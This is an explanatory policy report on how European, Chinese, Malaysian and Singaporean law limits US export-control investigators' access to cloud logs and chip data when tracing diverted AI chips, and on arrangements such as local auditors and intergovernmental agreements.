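Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases. The most obvious is a legal obligation, but the obligation must come from EU or member state law, so a BIS license condition does not qualify. The basis for public tasks has the same limit. Consent is doubtful because engineers may not feel free to refuse their employer. The contract basis requires a contract with the individual, and Larkfield's contract is with Tern. A fifth basis covers threats to somebody's life.

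That leaves "legitimate interests", which requires Larkfield to weigh its interest in avoiding an American penalty against the engineers' rights. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, thinks individuals' rights would usually outweigh a company's interest in avoiding sanctions by obeying a foreign law enforcement request, according to JD Supra's *GDPR*. 2B Advice's *Article 48 GDPR* (2025) adds that this basis does not cover storing data in advance in case investigators want it. A provider that kept every engineer's login history for years, only in case BIS asked for it, would therefore have a weak defense.

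Courts don't have to follow the EDPB, but its members decide whether to impose fines. For an unlawful transfer, they can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Articles 48 and 49

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an order from a foreign court or agency is enforceable in Europe only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which countries help each other gather evidence. A BIS subpoena sent directly to Frankfurt is therefore not enforceable there by itself. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *EDPB Finalizes Guidelines on Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities* notes that a foreign request does not in itself justify transferring data either.

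However, Article 48 leaves the GDPR's other grounds for transfer available. Four of Article 49's exceptions for particular situations might be relevant to Tern.

| Exception in Article 49 | Could Larkfield use it? |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Only if each person agrees after learning the risks, which would also warn Tern |
| Important reasons of public interest | Only if EU or national law recognizes the interest |
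| Legal claims | Perhaps, for records that are necessary in a particular proceeding |
| Compelling legitimate interests | Only as a last resort, for a one-off transfer about a few people, with notice to them and to the regulator |

Larkfield could try the public-interest exception, since the EU also controls exports of dual-use goods. But it would have to show that EU or national law recognizes the interest behind this particular transfer, which will be difficult if the only rule Tern broke is an American limit on remote use. The exception for legal claims looks stronger if BIS has already opened a case against Larkfield and the records are part of its defense. None of the four exceptions would support a twice-yearly report on every large customer's engineers.

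BIS would more likely serve its order on Larkfield's American parent, which would then ask its Frankfurt subsidiary for the file. 2B Advice says the EDPB treats a request within a corporate group under the general transfer rules, not Article 48. The subsidiary could rely on standard contractual clauses, which are terms the Commission has approved for sending data abroad. But these clauses require the parent to challenge a government demand if it has reasonable grounds to consider the demand unlawful, and to disclose as little as it can. The subsidiary would also need a legal basis under Article 6.

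Where Larkfield keeps its copies could therefore matter more than which article applies. If the parent already receives account holders' names for ordinary billing, it can answer a US order without requesting a new transfer. If it receives only company names and monthly totals, BIS will have to get the remaining records from Germany.

### European limits on sharing chip data

Data about machines usually falls outside the GDPR, but the EU's Data Act has protected non-personal data from some foreign government demands since September 2025. Article 32 of the Act, available on the EU's law database, EUR-Lex, sets out the procedure for handling these demands.

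1. A cloud provider must take adequate steps to prevent foreign government access to data held in the EU if that access would conflict with EU law or a member state's law.
2. As under the GDPR, a foreign order is enforceable in Europe only if it rests on an international agreement.
3. Without an agreement, a provider facing a possible conflict may comply only on three conditions. The foreign legal system must require orders to be specific and to give reasons. A court must be able to review the provider's objections. That court must also be able to consider the interests that European law protects.
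4. The provider may ask a national authority whether the conditions are met. If it gets no answer within a month, or the answer is no, it may refuse the request.
5. If it complies, it must hand over the minimum and tell the customer first. It may delay telling the customer while secrecy is necessary for law enforcement.

A temperature reading from an unrented chip is unlikely to conflict with any European law, so the three conditions would not apply to it. An allocation log could contain trade secrets, and Larkfield may have promised to keep it confidential. The Data Act's preamble lists trade secrets and confidentiality promises among the interests at stake.

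If BIS obtained a US court order for Tern's allocation logs, the order would probably meet these conditions, because investigators must give a judge specific facts about the case. An administrative subpoena that names Tern is also specific, and Larkfield could contest it in court, but BIS would not have to justify it to a judge beforehand. A standing demand for all large customers' logs would be the hardest to defend because it would not be linked to a suspect.

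Article 32 may not protect Tern, because the Data Act covers cloud providers that serve customers in the EU and Tern is in Singapore. Larkfield may have European customers in the same building, but that may not bring Tern's log under the Act.

The Digital Omnibus would change little about how cloud providers answer foreign orders. A marked-up copy of the Commission's proposal by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) shows that Article 32 would also cover other data holders, such as public bodies that release data for reuse. The conditions for answering an order would stay the same.

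National laws can add restrictions. A French law of 1968 makes it a crime to give foreign authorities commercial or technical information as evidence, except through treaty channels. If Larkfield kept the same log in Paris, an employee who emailed it to BIS could be prosecuted even if it contained no personal data.

### China's summons of Nvidia

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in its H20 chip. Nvidia had reduced the H20's performance to meet US export limits, and the US government had just agreed to let sales to China resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature.

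Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor when it announced the summons. Transformer suggests that the Chip Security Act had fueled Chinese concerns, although delay-based location checks need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. It adds that Nvidia sees backdoors and tracking as one problem, because it could lose foreign customers' trust over either.

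Chinese pressure on Nvidia continued after the denial. In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. A month later, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so this pressure does not prove that officials believed the backdoor claim. But the dispute still affected location checks in practice. When Nvidia's optional location software became public in December 2025, TRT World reported that analysts doubted whether China would let companies buy even the H200s that President Trump had just agreed to allow.

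Software that an owner can decline to install is a poor example of a backdoor, but a Chinese buyer can reasonably worry about any message its data center sends to an American company. The buyer can inspect the monitoring agent's open code, but not necessarily the chip's firmware. A location check that outside engineers could inspect completely would address the technical worry, though perhaps not the political one.

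### Chinese limits on giving data to BIS

Two Chinese laws, both in force since 2021, restrict giving data to foreign authorities. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. The law defines data as any record of information, so Article 36 covers allocation logs, chip telemetry and serial numbers. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same rule to personal information.

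BIS has an enforcement unit whose agents investigate crimes, so a Chinese court would probably treat BIS as a foreign law enforcement agency. If Tern's data cluster in Shenzhen contained the 2,400 missing chips, the cluster's operator could not lawfully send BIS their serial numbers without China's approval. China has no obvious reason to approve a request that would expose its companies' suppliers.

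These laws also affect honest buyers. Under the US licensing policy of January 2026, a Chinese company that receives certain chips must screen out unauthorized remote users. If BIS later asks for logs as proof, the laws could prevent a company that met this condition from proving it.

Even though Nvidia is not a law enforcement agency, Chinese officials could treat sending it the logs as an indirect disclosure if both companies knew that the logs were for BIS. China's separate rules on sending personal or important data abroad could also apply. The safest records for BIS are those that never depended on storage in China, such as Nvidia's sales records or Larkfield's logs in Johor.

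Chinese law also makes it harder, but not impossible, to check for hidden owners under the November rule. A Singapore customer may need its parent company in Shanghai to confirm who owns it. The parent can send a supplier an ordinary ownership statement more safely than it can answer a BIS questionnaire, and the supplier could also buy a report from a public company register.

### Malaysia's permit and disclosure plan

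In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring companies to get a permit before exporting high-performance American AI chips or moving them through the country, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Under the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, companies must also give 30 days' notice before moving an unlisted item if they know or suspect it will be misused.

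Export permits could help Malaysia work out how many chips should still be in the country. If companies imported 50,000 controlled chips and obtained permits to send 4,000 abroad, about 46,000 should remain, minus any they have scrapped. Officials would need a count of the chips in the country to check this, because smugglers are unlikely to apply for permits.

Malaysia's planned disclosure law, which would cover GPU imports and electricity use, should supply part of that count. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani announced the plan on November 12, 2026, and said the government also needed to know where each site was and which companies were behind it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*. Of 117 approved data center projects, 55 were operating. Johari also said some companies had rented space in local data centers, imported GPUs and later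 re-exported them.

Electricity figures will be much less useful than the chip count. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1 to 1.7 kilowatts depending on its workload, a site drawing 10 megawatts could be running about 5,900 to 10,000 chips. It could also be storing thousands more that draw no power. Tom's Hardware, quoted by The Vanguard USA, calls it "virtually impossible" to count chips from power alone. It also notes that the minister did not say whether sites would have to report serial numbers or admit inspectors.

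Another part of the plan might deter sham data centers. Malaysia wants to bill operators for electricity capacity that they reserve but don't use. A company that leased space only to make its chip orders look plausible would have to pay for its unused capacity, though the cost would be small compared with the value of a large shipment.

The plan has a larger gap on remote use. The ministry told the Malaysian newspaper The Star that it did not yet have details of data centers' Chinese customers. According to The Jakarta Post, the ministry is still gathering customer information and will require disclosures only for GPUs under US controls. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said confidentiality agreements bind most operators. He also pointed to colocation, in which a company rents space and power for its own machines. The landlord may know how much electricity those machines use without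 knowing who logs in to them, so the law would have to cover the tenant as well.

The government's position on enforcement has also changed. On November 12, Johari said it had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. By November 24, he said agencies were verifying information about the company, and he referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister. The New York Times had reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, according to a photo caption in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

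CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021. Malaysia therefore has reason to keep American suppliers satisfied without frightening Chinese customers. Its data center bill should reach parliament in 2027, possibly after the US rule's February deadline for existing providers.

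### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore has used ordinary fraud law against suspected chip diversion. In February 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers, from companies including Dell and Super Micro, went on to Malaysia. Prosecutors later told the court that the case involved about $390 million in transactions. According to reports repeated in Transformer, the charges arose from evidence that chips were going to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

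A fraud charge suits Singapore because its government says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. Prosecutors have to show that the defendants deceived a supplier, but not that the servers reached China or that their export broke American law. The order form and end-user declaration would therefore be the central evidence, and the serial numbers could show that the equipment went somewhere other than the declared user's site.

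Fraud law does not cover every cloud case. A company that truthfully tells its supplier it will rent chips to Chinese customers has not deceived the supplier, even if BIS later finds that it needed a license. But if a shell company falsely names a Singapore startup as the user, the lie that hides the real customer from BIS could also be evidence of fraud in Singapore.

### Consent to inspections

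International law bars a state from exercising police or regulatory powers inside another without permission. A BIS official in Washington can telephone a buyer in Johor but needs Malaysia's consent to carry out an official inspection there. The owner's consent may not be enough, and an American license condition binds the company but not Malaysia.

In the Megaspeed inquiry, BIS agents carried out their June 2025 check in Singapore with local law enforcement officers. Johari offered less cooperation on November 12, when he said US authorities could always "check with the government" if they wanted confirmation. In that case, Malaysia might inspect a site itself and give BIS the result. BIS would avoid a dispute over sovereignty, but would depend on Malaysian inspectors to tell working servers from dummies.

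China has allowed some American end-use checks under a 2004 understanding, with officials from its commerce ministry present. BIS cannot force a host government to allow a check, and delays became common enough that in October 2022 it announced a penalty for the companies it was unable to check. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes it harder for American firms to sell to that company. After another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

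Like Nvidia's no-sale list, this pressure works only on a company that wants more American goods. The policy can also punish an honest buyer whose government refuses to allow an inspection, so a blocked inspection is weak evidence that the buyer has diverted anything.

### When two states give opposite orders

If a US judge orders Larkfield to produce the German file within 14 days and a German regulator says sending it would be illegal, Larkfield cannot fully obey both. It can ask the judge to narrow the order or to wait for a treaty request, but the judge can refuse.

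In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. US District Court* (1987), which involved the French law of 1968, the Supreme Court said a foreign ban on disclosure does not remove an American court's power to order it. Judges weigh how important the records are, how specific the request is, where the records came from, whether there is another way to get the information, and the interests of both countries. Larkfield would have a fairly good argument against producing 30 engineers' login histories if Tern's allocation log was enough, but a weaker one for withholding the only file that could locate the missing chips.

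In 2019, a US federal appeals court upheld contempt findings against three Chinese banks, each facing a fine of $50,000 a day, for refusing to produce records about a company suspected of helping North Korea evade sanctions. The banks argued that Chinese law forbade disclosure and that the United States should request the records through its legal assistance agreement with China. The courts rejected these arguments, partly because China had responded poorly to earlier requests.

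At that rate, a company that refused to comply for a year would owe about $18 million. China's Data Security Law caps the corporate fine for disclosure without approval at 5 million yuan, or roughly $700,000, so a company comparing only these figures might obey the American court. But China can also suspend the company's business or revoke its permits, and can fine the employees responsible. An employee in Shanghai may therefore refuse an instruction to disclose the data, even if disclosure would save the parent company money.

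The threat may also be weaker against a small data center operator that does no business in the United States. US courts could press the Chinese banks because the banks did business there.

### Contracts, auditors and yes-or-no answers

Providers can prevent some conflicts with contract terms. If Larkfield's customers agreed in advance to disclosure, as suggested earlier for US law, much of the confidentiality problem under the Data Act would also disappear. Suppliers already influence whom cloud companies serve. Nvidia told its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers below half of new business, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Vanguard USA. But a contract with Tern cannot waive its engineers' privacy rights, and no private agreement overrides Article 36 in China.

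A local auditor could review Tern's full records in Frankfurt and send BIS only findings about the company. Larkfield would still need a European legal basis for showing the auditor personal data, but it would avoid most of the rules on foreign transfers. The host government should approve the arrangement beforehand. In Switzerland, for example, it can be a crime even for a private person to carry out official acts for a foreign state without permission.

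BIS could ask the auditor a yes-or-no question, such as "Do restricted companies have access to more than 12 million TPP at this site?" A yes would justify a formal request for the customer's name and logs; otherwise, a routine check would end there. The answer contains no information about individual engineers, and a company can give it without revealing its exact capacity.

Repeated questions can undo this protection. If a customer has between 1 and 1,024 chips, BIS could find the exact number with ten yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining range. The agreement would therefore need to fix the thresholds and limit how often BIS can ask. An answer is also no more reliable than the records behind it, so the auditor should have to keep the evidence to let a second auditor check a sample of the answers.

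Agreements between governments would solve the most serious legal problem in Europe, because both Article 48 of the GDPR and Article 32 of the Data Act recognize orders based on them. The existing legal assistance treaties are slow. In its 2018 proposal for new rules on electronic evidence, the European Commission put the usual time for a request at about ten months. The treaties also mainly serve criminal cases, so BIS could not use them for routine checks. An agreement designed for chips could set a shorter deadline for a few narrow questions and leave requests for names or content to the courts.

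Malaysia looks like the best place to try an arrangement for checking exported chips, since its government has already offered to confirm facts for US authorities and has not finished its own law. BIS could send a list of exported serial numbers, and Malaysian inspectors could report which chips passed an identity check, which the owner had lawfully exported and which nobody could find. Malaysia would need to add serial numbers and site visits to its plan, and would probably want something in return, such as faster licenses for data centers that pass.

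Such an agreement with China is much less likely, because the answers could help the United States restrict Chinese companies further. Using local auditors would not avoid the problem, since their findings would also be data stored in China. Before licensing chips for sale there, BIS can ask Chinese officials to approve a limited report. If they refuse, BIS will have to decide whether to grant the license without a way to check how the buyer uses the chips.
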